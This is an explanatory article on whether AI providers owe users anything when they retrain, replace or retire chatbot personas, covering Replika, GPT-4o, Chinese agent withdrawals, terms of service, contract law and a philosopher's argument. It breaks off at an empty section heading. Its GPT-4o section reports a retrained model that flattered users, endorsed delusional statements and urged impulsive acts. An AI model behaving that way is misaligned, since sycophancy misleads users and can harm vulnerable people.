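# Liability for changing the personality of AI products that users rely on

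## How an AI product's personality is changed after release

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika run on computers that their providers control. A provider is the company that runs the product and can alter it, whether or not it trained the underlying model. It can change how the product talks at any time for every user at once, and users cannot keep the old version by declining the update. Users notice such changes in the product's persona, or personality, which is the stable manner, tone, values and remembered history by which they recognise it from day to day. Some people build their work around a persona, while others treat it as a friend or partner. When the provider alters or withdraws it, they lose something they relied on, even if the service keeps running and the new version is more capable.

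Providers often have good reasons to change a product's persona. It can flatter people into bad decisions, reinforce a delusion or talk to a child about sex. Providers usually respond with a safety update, which is a change to a deployed product made mainly to reduce harm to users or others. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for a loss or to put it right. In principle, a provider could be liable for making a safety update or for failing to make one.

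Some people think providers should be free to change their own products. Others think that a company that invites people to rely on a persona owes them something when it takes the persona away, perhaps notice or a period of legacy access, in which existing users can keep the earlier version. A third group focuses on injuries and argues that a provider who knows its persona is harming people must change it promptly. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided a user's claim over a changed persona, so the arguments are based on related law about disabled devices, digital services and defective products. How well those comparisons fit depends on what exactly providers change.

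### What produces a persona

No single component holds the persona. Several produce it together, and the provider can alter most of them without touching the rest.

The deepest layer of the product is the language model, a program that continues text using billions of numerical settings called weights. Developers first pre-train the model, adjusting the weights until it predicts an enormous body of text well. It can then imitate almost any voice, and post-training narrows it to one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for ChatGPT. Staff fine-tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals track whether an answer is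 correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. If users' approval counts for more, the finished model will tend to agree with people more. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and within a year it had released five major updates focused on the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training and all under the same name.

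A provider can also change the personality by rewriting the system prompt, which consists of written instructions that users normally do not see and that the provider places before every conversation. Rewriting it requires no training and can reach all users within hours. The effect is shallower than that of training, because the model's weights still incline it towards its trained habits.

Memory is the store of facts and past conversations that the software feeds back to the model so that it can refer to what the user said earlier. Clearing or shortening this store removes the product's history with the user but leaves its manner intact. The companion app Chai did something similar when it limited visible chat history to 14 days, a case included in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), which compares such events across platforms. Memory can also affect manner. OpenAI saw cases in which it made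 flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Filters are separate checks on the model's inputs or outputs. A filter can replace the model's answer with a stock phrase, so a companion that used to discuss a subject freely now refuses to, even though the model has not changed.

Routing determines which model answers. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. It would do so whichever model the user had picked. This lets the company change which model writes part of the conversation without retraining any model.

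Users also set part of the personality themselves. On many companion apps they write the character's name, background and way of speaking, and on ChatGPT they can choose among preset styles. These choices last only as long as the provider supports them.

Whether a persona survives a change depends on users' perceptions as well as on the software. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied posts by Chinese users who were trying to save or rebuild their companions. The users looked for shared memories, a familiar tone, writing style and form of address, and a companion that still took the initiative and showed concern. Some also considered technical conditions, such as the underlying model, its memory capacity or its voice. They judged overall whether the companion was still the same one, and restoring saved conversations was not always enough. De Freitas,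 Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, use the term identity discontinuity for a user's perception that a companion is no longer the same one after a change. They cite earlier experiments in which people treated a change in someone's morality or personality as a deeper break than a change in memories. If that carries over to chatbots, changes to post-training are the most likely to make a companion seem like a different one, and saved chats are a poor substitute for the original companion.

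### Retraining, replacement and retirement

Retraining changes the weights of a model that keeps its name and its place in the product. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in an update on 3 October 2025 to better recognise people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standard. Replacement puts a different model behind the same interface, so a user who opens an old conversation continues it with the new model. Retirement ends users' access to a particular model while the rest of the service continues.

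Providers tend to retire a model and replace it in one step, because some model has to continue old conversations. A firm can instead add a new model and leave the old one in the menu, as OpenAI ended up doing with GPT-4o for six months. Users can see when a model is retired, because it disappears from the menu on a particular date. But a provider can retrain a model without changing its name or announcing the change, and a user who senses a difference may have no way to confirm it.

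Many changes involve no new model. *Disrupted Companionship* lists feature removals, limits on access and the loss of one way of reaching the service as separate categories. Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, barred users under 18. SpicyChat lost its iPhone app, and its users had to move to the web version. The most complete case is Soulmate, a companion service that closed, eliminating every persona on it.

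Providers also have different motives for these changes. A provider may act for safety because it has seen its product hurt people, or it may act because a regulator has ordered it to or new rules are about to apply. Commercial motives include the cost of running old models and the wish for a simpler product. Companies seldom separate safety reasons from commercial ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a page for software developers, says the company retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, which combines the two. This complicates any proposal to treat safety updates more leniently in law, because a company can describe almost any new model as safer than the last.

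### Replika, February to March 2023

Replika is a companion app that its owner, Luka, markets as an AI "who cares". About half of its users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, could engage in erotic role play, exchanging sexual messages with their companion.

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content through the app. The company had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for all users, not just those in Italy. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered the same messages with a blunt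 request to change the subject. The company may have adjusted its filters several more times in the following weeks.

Customers reportedly did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. They still had the app, their accounts and a companion that made ordinary conversation, but many felt they had lost a partner. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let users return to their original companions, including erotic role play, but only if they had signed up before 1 February.

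The order explains the timing of the removal better than its scope, because the order concerned Italians' data and children's access, while the removal affected adults in every country where the app ran. It is hard to say from outside whether Luka could have satisfied the regulator with age checks alone. But the March offer shows that the company could run an old and a new persona side by side for different groups of users once it chose to.

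### GPT-4o, April 2025 to January 2027

People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT went through four changes in ten months, and the model's remaining versions for software developers are due to shut down in January 2027.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a retrained version of the model that was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The retraining used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes answers that endorsed harmful and delusional statements. Before the launch, the model had done well in automated tests, and the small sample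 of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reaction.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that the April update had changed the model's weights as well as the system prompt, which explains why a new prompt could only reduce the problem. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected users to find the change subtle. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future. The rollback was a safety update that also restored the persona users were used to, so safety and continuity can call for the same change, at least when the harmful persona is only four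 days old.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from each consumer ChatGPT account when that account received GPT-5. Old conversations reopened under the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. The software blogger Willison (2025) noted the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that OpenAI's release notes listed the models being retired but allowed no transition period. One stated aim was to make choosing a model less confusing. Safety was also a background concern, as OpenAI had written a week earlier that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The removal did not affect the API, through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models, so developers still had GPT-4o.

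In response to immediate protests from users, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit on 8 August that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to support it. By 12 August all paying users had it in their menu again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. Free users did not get it back. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, traced the protest to people's dependence on the model for their work and their attachment to it as a companion.

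From September, ChatGPT did not always use GPT-4o to answer users who had selected it. OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would route sensitive conversations to other models, but gave no start date. Towards the end of the month, users noticed replies that did not seem to come from the model they had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that the system switched models message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users could not turn the routing off or easily tell when a switch had happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a later revision, which sent sensitive messages to the faster GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model. The users'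 campaign has called the rerouting silent and without notice. That is a fair description of the individual switches, but OpenAI had announced the policy more than three weeks before users noticed them.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It explained that newer models had incorporated what people liked about GPT-4o, and that users could now pick a base style such as Friendly and adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of the replies. It also said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI did not claim in the announcement that GPT-4o was unsafe.

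OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that users kept their conversations and projects, which now continue on newer models. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom GPTs (chatbots they had configured for their own purposes) until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else. OpenAI also retired one of the replacements, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. It had named GPT-5.1 as one of two models shaped by feedback from GPT-4o's users.

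This time OpenAI did not reverse the decision. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), dated 10 February, demanded the return of the older models to ChatGPT, the public release of their text-only weights, and a signed apology from OpenAI's leadership for what the campaign called deception, silent rerouting and staff mockery of users. The campaign threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions if the company did not agree by the end of 12 February. The text is a polemic, and much of it alleges motives that nobody outside OpenAI could know, but two of its points are more substantial. The campaign says OpenAI calculated its figure of 0.1 per cent on a base of some 800 million people, most of them on free accounts that could not select GPT-4o. OpenAI did not state the base, but on the campaign's assumption 0.1 per cent would still be about 800,000 people. The campaign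 also says that thousands of people renewed their subscriptions because of OpenAI's assurances. Altman had promised plenty of notice and, by the campaign's account, had said on a livestream in October 2025 that OpenAI had no plans to retire the model. Notice was a common theme among supporters. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which sorted the movement's posts by subject, has a separate category for complaints about notice periods, the pace of retirement and the readiness of replacements.

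The campaign to save GPT-4o has continued since OpenAI retired the model. About thirty people held a vigil outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February. By 11 October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures and a separate petition for release of the weights had 472, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The campaign's demands have shrunk. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, to promise not to delete them, and OpenAI had not replied. The report contrasts this with Anthropic, which promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists, and which kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it. It also notes that families have been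 suing OpenAI since August 2025 over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, and that several of the complaints centre on GPT-4o's warmth.

Developers have had more notice before a model is removed. They use dated versions of a model, called snapshots, which OpenAI leaves unchanged until it shuts them down. On 18 November 2025, OpenAI gave notice that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026. On 22 April 2026, it gave notice that it would shut down the original GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024, on 23 October. On 14 October 2026, it gave notice that it will shut down the last two general-purpose GPT-4o snapshots, from August and November 2024, on 14 January 2027.

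Three months' notice is half the minimum that OpenAI's policy sets for generally available models. The policy allows a faster timetable where safety or compliance concerns require one, but OpenAI gave no such reason for the January dates. It may not class these snapshots as generally available. A user on OpenAI's community forum complained on 30 October that the shutdown lacked the required notice. Even so, developers received about six times as much notice as ChatGPT's consumers, the group most attached to GPT-4o's manner, received in January. Some developers may also be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

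### China, summer 2026

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese state agencies issued interim measures, effective 15 July, on services that simulate a human personality to provide sustained emotional interaction. At the time, the general-purpose chatbots of Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba all let users build agents, which were characters with their own configuration and chat history. Users had created virtual lovers, pets, invented figures and versions of dead relatives. All three companies closed the feature within about two weeks of one another but kept the chatbots running.

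Tencent's Yuanbao was the first to close its feature, on 30 June. It advised users to copy or screenshot their conversations beforehand because the records would no longer appear afterwards. ByteDance's Doubao, whose notice was public by 4 July, shut its agents down on 15 July but let users view and save the agents' details and histories until 15 October. Alibaba's Qianwen set two dates, 10 July for user-created and human-like agents and 15 July for agent functions more broadly. Yuan and colleagues could not establish whether Qianwen had planned two stages or changed its plan. Qianwen users lost access to their histories when the agents were withdrawn.

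Dedicated companion apps stayed open. Maoxiang blocked some interactions for minors and introduced reminders every two hours. Doubao, in its notice, directed users to Maoxiang to create new agents but did not promise that they could move their existing companions there. Xingye's mode for minors asked for a guardian's details, offered fewer agents and closed from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Zhumengdao announced a review of existing content, clearer labelling of AI and better complaint channels.

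Many users concluded that if Xingye could comply and stay open, Doubao could have too. Others replied that the apps differed in their safeguards, functions and intended users. Yuan and colleagues take neither side, and warn that the timing does not prove that the measures caused the withdrawals. The measures also did not prescribe one way of withdrawing. For example, they require notice of termination but set no minimum period. The three large companies therefore had at least some choice over how they closed their agents. Doubao's users had three months to retrieve a companion's history after it stopped answering, while Qianwen's had none.

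| Event | Change | Reason | Notice | What users kept | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role play removed worldwide | Italian order about minors | Unclear | App, account, ordinary conversation | 24 March, for users from before 1 February |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Retraining; more flattery | Better use of feedback and memory | None | Access to the retrained model | Within days, for all |
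| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Retired, replaced by GPT-5 | Simpler choice of models | None | Chats, on GPT-5 | Within days, for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Retired | Low use, newer models | 15 days | Chats, on newer models; style settings | None |
| Yuanbao, 30 June 2026 | User-made agents withdrawn | New rules due, cause unproven | Date unknown | Whatever users had saved | None recorded by 10 August |
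| Doubao, 15 July 2026 | User-made agents withdrawn | New rules, cause unproven | Public by 4 July | Histories until 15 October | None recorded by 10 August |
| Qianwen, 10 and 15 July 2026 | User-made agents withdrawn | New rules, cause unproven | Public by 4 July | Whatever users had saved | None recorded by 10 August |

### The legal routes

A user who wanted money or a court order after a change like these would have to sue under an existing kind of claim. In a contract claim, the user argues that the provider broke a promise. The first obstacle is usually the terms of service, in which providers commonly reserve the right to change or end the product. A user might also sue for breach of warranty, which is a promise about what a product is or does. The seller may make that promise expressly, for instance in advertising, or the law may imply it into the sale. Consumer-protection statutes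 forbid unfair or misleading commercial conduct, and some also set standards that a digital service must meet whatever the contract says. Public authorities, as well as individual users, can often enforce these statutes. Negligence requires proof that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injury it causes, even without proof of carelessness. The user must persuade the court that a chatbot is a product and that its persona was defective, and the harm must be of a kind the rule covers, traditionally bodily injury or property damage.

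## The case for leaving providers free to change their models

Subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude pay for access to a service that keeps changing, and they usually want it to change. They expect the model to know about recent events, make fewer mistakes and refuse fewer reasonable requests, and the provider can deliver that only by altering the model. On this view, nobody has bought the persona, which is just how the service talks at the moment. GPT-4o's history supports the point, since the version that campaigners want published is a revision from March 2025, ten months after launch. If users in May 2024 had had a right to keep the original persona, OpenAI might never have made that revision.

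Keeping an old model available also costs money even when few people use it, because its weights have to stay in the memory of expensive chips. The chips process many users' messages together, so each reply costs more as users leave. The campaign says its members would pay. #Keep4o Community (2026) proposes a "legacy tier", an extra subscription with a daily limit on use, for example 50,000 tokens (word fragments) on a basic plan and 200,000 on a premium one. The proposal includes no price and no estimate of how many people would subscribe, so it is hard to tell whether the fees would cover the costs. Still, if cost is the only problem, a provider could charge more for an old model instead of withdrawing it.

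The need for repairs is a better argument. The campaign wants the model on its legacy tier never to be updated, because customers would be paying for the model they know. A provider that sold such a plan would be promising not to fix faults it had not yet found. A duty to preserve every released persona would have required OpenAI to keep offering the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 to anyone who liked it. Other people's rights can also force a change. *Disrupted Companionship* includes Character.AI's removal of copyrighted personas among its cases, and a promise to users could not have given the company the right to use someone else's characters.

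These arguments are more persuasive about whether a provider may change a persona than about how. An urgent fault may leave no time for notice. But OpenAI did not call GPT-4o unsafe when it retired the model, and it is hard to see why the cost of keeping it for a few more months required a 15-day deadline.

### What the terms allow

Providers have written this freedom into their contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its chatbot Claude, took effect on 8 October 2025, and Character.AI's terms date from 27 August 2025. Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review, quotes many of their clauses. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the liability cap.

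| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | May update the service, for reasons that include safety and ordinary development | May modify the service at any time without notice | May change the terms at its discretion, with 30 days' notice of material changes |
| Ending access | Advance notice if it discontinues its services | Will try to give reasonable notice if it stops offering a service, except in urgent cases | May end a user's access for any reason without notice |
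| Refunds | Prepaid, unused services if it discontinues them | Pro rata if it ends a subscription bought on its website and the user has not broken the terms | None, unless the law requires one |
| Liability cap | Fees for the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | Fees for the past six months or $100, whichever is greater | All fees paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| Disputes | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out; no class actions | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out; no class actions; one year to bring a claim |

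The promises of notice in OpenAI's terms do not cover a change of persona. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm the user, but introducing a new model does not change the terms. It also promises notice and a refund if it discontinues its "Services", which it defines as ChatGPT, DALL·E and its other services for individuals. A subscriber could argue that GPT-4o was a service in its own right, but ChatGPT kept running after OpenAI removed the model.

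Anthropic warns more bluntly that its services "are novel and will change", and it disclaims liability for any change. But a Claude user can more easily take a complaint to court, because Anthropic's terms contain neither an arbitration clause nor a ban on class actions. Terms.Law wrongly lists Anthropic as requiring arbitration, so its summary of Character.AI's terms may also contain errors.

Character.AI's users own the characters they create, but that ownership does not oblige the company to keep running the model that voices them. The company also disclaims responsibility for failing to store users' data. Replika's *Refund Policy* treats a subscription as used as soon as the customer has access, and rules out refunds for any time remaining. Customers who paid through Apple or Google must request refunds from those companies.

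Arbitration is a private hearing before a decision-maker whose ruling binds both sides. For someone who pays $20 a month, the ban on class actions probably matters more than the cap on damages, since few people would hire a lawyer to recover one month's fee. OpenAI lets users take individual cases to small claims court. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, OpenAI's terms group the claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Batching weakens a tactic consumers' lawyers have used against other companies, filing so many separate claims that the fees alone push the company to settle.

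Companies do invoke these clauses. *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* (Riley, 2025) reports that Microsoft argued that ChatGPT subscribers suing it under competition law were trying to avoid the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms. In an injury case, a parent told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI had forced the family into arbitration, relying on a contract that their son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100.

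When Replika changed its companions in 2023, no regulatory framework that applied to the company required it to get users' consent or support them through the transition, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which argues for such safeguards. That is roughly right for the United States, though European law already limited some changes to digital services.

### Limits in US contract law

For EEJournal's *Help! My Product Is Suing Me!*, a columnist asked several lawyers whether a manufacturer may remove product features through a software update. They treated this as a contract question and thought the likely remedy was a refund, although customers have since used other areas of law to sue over connected products. The lawyers reasoned partly that people can decline an update or go back to the earlier version. Chatbot users can do neither, so their consent has to come from the terms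 they accepted.

American courts enforce such terms only within limits. They developed those limits in disputes over telephone service, bank accounts and jobs, so applying them to a persona means arguing by analogy. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law, so decisions by California courts are the most relevant.

A company cannot change a contract by posting new terms where the customer has no reason to look. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause against a telephone customer because his provider had added it on its website without telling him. The new terms were only an offer, and he could not accept an offer he did not know about. This rule protects users against new terms but does little for someone whose original contract already lets the provider change the model.

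Every contract also carries an implied duty of good faith, which stops one side from using its discretion to deprive the other of what the contract promised. California courts will not use that duty to override a power that the contract expressly grants. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), the state's Supreme Court let a landlord end a lease to capture the profit from higher rents, because the lease allowed it. But in *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeals court held that a bank's general power to change account terms did not let it impose arbitration, a subject the original agreements had not covered. By analogy, a provider that retrains a model to make it safer is doing what its terms foresee, but it would be harder to defend selling annual plans by promoting a feature the provider already intended to remove.

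If a company can drop its promise whenever it likes, the promise is illusory and cannot support a contract. As written, Anthropic's power to modify or discontinue anything without notice comes close to making its promise illusory. Courts often uphold such contracts by reading in limits on that kind of power. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court allowed an employer to end a job-security policy that had no fixed term, provided it had kept the policy for a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice and left alone any benefits employees had already earned. A chatbot user might ask for similar limits. Proving the provider's promise illusory would be less useful, because the user would then have no promise to enforce, though it could still free them from a clause that binds them. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration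 clause because Blockbuster could rewrite it at any time.

Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. In California, the customer has to show that they had no real choice about the term, or that it took them by surprise, and that it is unreasonably one-sided. A chatbot's take-it-or-leave-it terms help to meet the first requirement. Character.AI's one-year deadline is easier to call unreasonably one-sided than a power to update software, which benefits users too. Federal law on arbitration narrows this defence. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court stopped California from applying a general rule that had made most class-action waivers in consumer contracts unconscionable.

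When a court strikes out a clause, it must decide what the provider originally promised. The answer depends heavily on how the customer paid.

### A monthly subscriber and a lifetime customer

A subscriber who paid $20 for ChatGPT Plus on 28 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, lost the model for the last 15 of the 31 days covered. Even if GPT-4o accounted for the subscription's whole value, that loss was worth less than $10, and the subscriber still had ChatGPT's other models. They could cancel before the next payment, and anyone who renewed after 29 January did so after the announcement.

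To recover more, the subscriber would need a promise that GPT-4o would stay. Altman reportedly said that OpenAI had no plans to retire it, but that was a statement of the company's intentions at the time, not a commitment. OpenAI's terms also state that they are the entire agreement and replace earlier ones, though critics reply that such terms do not cancel users' reliance on a product when the company encouraged it.

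A customer who paid Replika $299.99 for life in early January 2023 was in a much stronger position when Luka removed erotic role play a month later. The price equalled 15 months at the monthly rate, so the customer was still 14 months from breaking even. Because they had paid in full, they could not withhold the next payment, and Luka could not cite a later renewal as acceptance of the change. The word "lifetime" is a promise about duration, and courts tend to read an unclear promise against the company that wrote it. The promise would be nearly empty if Luka could remove anything it liked after taking the money, which gives a court a reason to infer a limit on what Luka could remove. Replika's current refund policy treats content as used once the customer gets access, which is also hard to apply to a plan meant to last for life.

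The claim still has weaknesses. Lifetime access to an app does not obviously include every feature, so the customer would have to show that Luka had used erotic role play to sell the plan. Luka also restored the feature to existing customers after seven weeks, and seven weeks of access would have cost about $32 at the monthly price. If Luka had never restored it, the customer could have sought a large part of the $299.99.

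Liability caps based on recent payments particularly disadvantage people who pay once. OpenAI's formula counts only payments from the past 12 months, so someone who made a single $300 payment two years ago could recover at most $100. Character.AI's formula would count the full $300.

### Claims so far

No court appears to have decided either kind of claim. Arbitration is usually private, so a user could have won or lost there without the result becoming public.

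However, users have complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. FedScoop's *OpenAI Data Recovery Denial* collects such complaints, several of which concern the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. One Plus subscriber had used the withdrawn models for research and asked for at least 12 months of legacy access or an affordable add-on. A free user who had been using GPT-4o in psychologist-guided rehabilitation reported that a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication after the model was removed. Another subscriber accused OpenAI of keeping the GPT-4o label in the menu while running a different model.

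Four of the complaints, including ones from Singapore, China and Taiwan, share a heading and much of their wording, which suggests that users coordinated them. The users who filed them wanted OpenAI to adopt a public policy on model removals, with a transition period of at least 12 months. Three of these users estimated how long they would need to rewrite their prompts or adapt to the new model, and their estimates ranged from 24 to 250 hours. The user with the highest estimate valued that time at about $12,500, far more than a Plus subscriber could recover under OpenAI's liability cap.

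In their FTC complaints, these users mostly alleged unfair or deceptive conduct. Going to the agency avoids some of the obstacles in the terms of service, because an arbitration clause between a company and its customers does not bind a public agency. But the FTC does not resolve individual complaints. It uses them to decide what to investigate, and the collection shows no outcome for any complaint about GPT-4o.

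The campaign has also approached state authorities. Two researchers surveyed 645 users and prepared the results, published on 6 February 2026, for the justice departments of California and Delaware. In May, #Keep4o Community reported that OpenAI had not responded to the survey. The group did not mention any lawsuit or action by either state.

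## The case that encouraging reliance creates duties to users

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that a provider can comply with its terms of service and still wrong people it encouraged to depend on its product. His argument is about what providers owe users morally. To hold a provider liable, a court would also need a legal duty, which might come from a new rule or from older law on broken promises and careless help.

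### Lange's argument

Lange counts the provider as a third party to a conversation between a user and an AI companion, because the provider has what he calls constitutive control over the companion. It decides how the companion responds, can change those responses without the companion being able to resist, and can end the companion. Nobody outside a human friendship has all three powers, though an employer or a therapist may influence one of the friends. The provider can have this control without foreseeing every reply, because it sets the limits within which the companion responds. Users who choose a companion's name and character also work within those limits.

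Lange sets out three conditions a relationship must meet for commitment, vulnerability and reconciliation to make sense in it. Independence means that each party's contributions come from that party and not from an outsider's specifications. Non-Control means that no outsider can decide at its own discretion how either party behaves. Non-Substitutability means that no outsider can replace or rebuild one party while the relationship formally continues. These conditions still allow considerable outside influence. Parents who employ a nanny set her duties and can dismiss her, but they cannot change her temperament, and if they dislike it they have to hire someone else. An AI companion meets none of the conditions. Its provider specifies its warmth, can remove that warmth overnight, and can hand the user's old conversations to a different model, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

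The provider can therefore change the relationship from outside, and the user has nobody inside it to hold responsible. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath Roxane's balcony and tells Christian what to say to win her. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she could not hold Christian to words that were never his, and nothing she said to Christian would be addressed to Cyrano. A Replika user who reproached a companion for turning cold in February 2023 had the same problem, because Luka had made the change. By this reasoning, when Luka brought the old companions back in March, it was making another product decision rather than making amends.

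Lange thinks the wrong comes from combining this power with a design that leads users to expect a personal relationship. Having the power is not wrong in itself. The maker of a calculator app also has it, but nobody designs a calculator to win people's confidence. Lange argues for his view in two stages.

The argument starts from a principle of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's. If you intentionally lead someone to expect something, knowing they will rely on it, you take on obligations regarding that expectation. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust cannot escape those obligations by saying he never formally promised anything. If the adviser's firm scripted the whole approach, the firm has obligations too. The provider of an AI companion is like the firm, because it designs the memory, warmth and attentiveness that produce the reliance, and it profits from them.

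Lange then supposes that the firm meets all these obligations, paying fair compensation and giving notice of changes, but still encourages clients to expect a personal continuity that it keeps the power to end. He thinks this is wrong because the firm has created expectations that its structure cannot support. He concludes that designing such a companion is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning there is a weighty reason against it that stronger reasons can outweigh. Even when they do, the provider owes its users something.

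Lange does not ask providers to keep a companion running forever. They can instead stop implying that it will last, or soften the loss with measures such as advance notice.

The first stage is more useful to a plaintiff. The wrong in the second stage exists from the day the product launches, and Lange says it remains even if the provider never makes a harmful change. Courts usually compensate people for a loss that some act caused, so an ongoing design defect is a better reason to regulate companions than to award damages over a particular update.

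ChatGPT is a harder case than Replika because OpenAI did not build it mainly as a companion. Nick Turley told Heath, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, that people calling it their only friend felt like "a side effect". Lange says his argument applies with less force to products like this. If a provider can foresee that people will use its product as a companion and lets them, it must either design the product to disengage or accept the obligations that follow. OpenAI could certainly foresee this after the protests of August 2025. But making a warm model disengage changes its persona, and users objected to a very similar change when OpenAI routed their sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o.

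### Three objections

Lange argues that a companion's design leads users to expect commitment from it, whatever they believe about its nature. He is answering the objection that users who know a companion is software have no grounds for that expectation. Research on users supports him up to a point. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, cite findings that people typically know a companion is not a real person and still find the conversations meaningful. But Lange needs the expectation to be warranted as well as felt, and someone who has already lived through one sudden change has less reason to expect stability. A better answer to the objection is that users can't tell from a companion being software whether its provider will change it next month. They can reasonably be mistaken about that, especially if the companion keeps saying that it will always be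 there.

Providers also disclose in their terms of service that they can change the product. Lange again compares them to a financial adviser, who cannot use a clause saying that "no fiduciary relationship is intended" to cancel obligations created by months of conduct. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or a doctor, who must put another person's interests first. The comparison assumes part of what Lange has to prove, because the law already imposes special duties on many advisers but not yet on chatbot companies. His reply is convincing about small print, but it would be weaker against a provider whose companion told users during the conversation that its personality might change. That warning would lower users' expectations as they form, although users would still have nobody in the conversation to hold responsible.

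The objection about novelists is harder to answer. A novelist has complete control over a character that readers come to love, yet few people think the novelist wrongs readers by killing the character. Lange answers that a companion engages the user in a long two-way exchange designed to cultivate the norms of a relationship. That separates Replika from a novel, but characters in computer games also respond to the player, so the difference is partly one of degree. A plainer difference, which Lange does not use, is that a reader who hates the sequel still has the first book, whereas Luka altered the companions its customers already had.

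### Crootof's proposals for connected products

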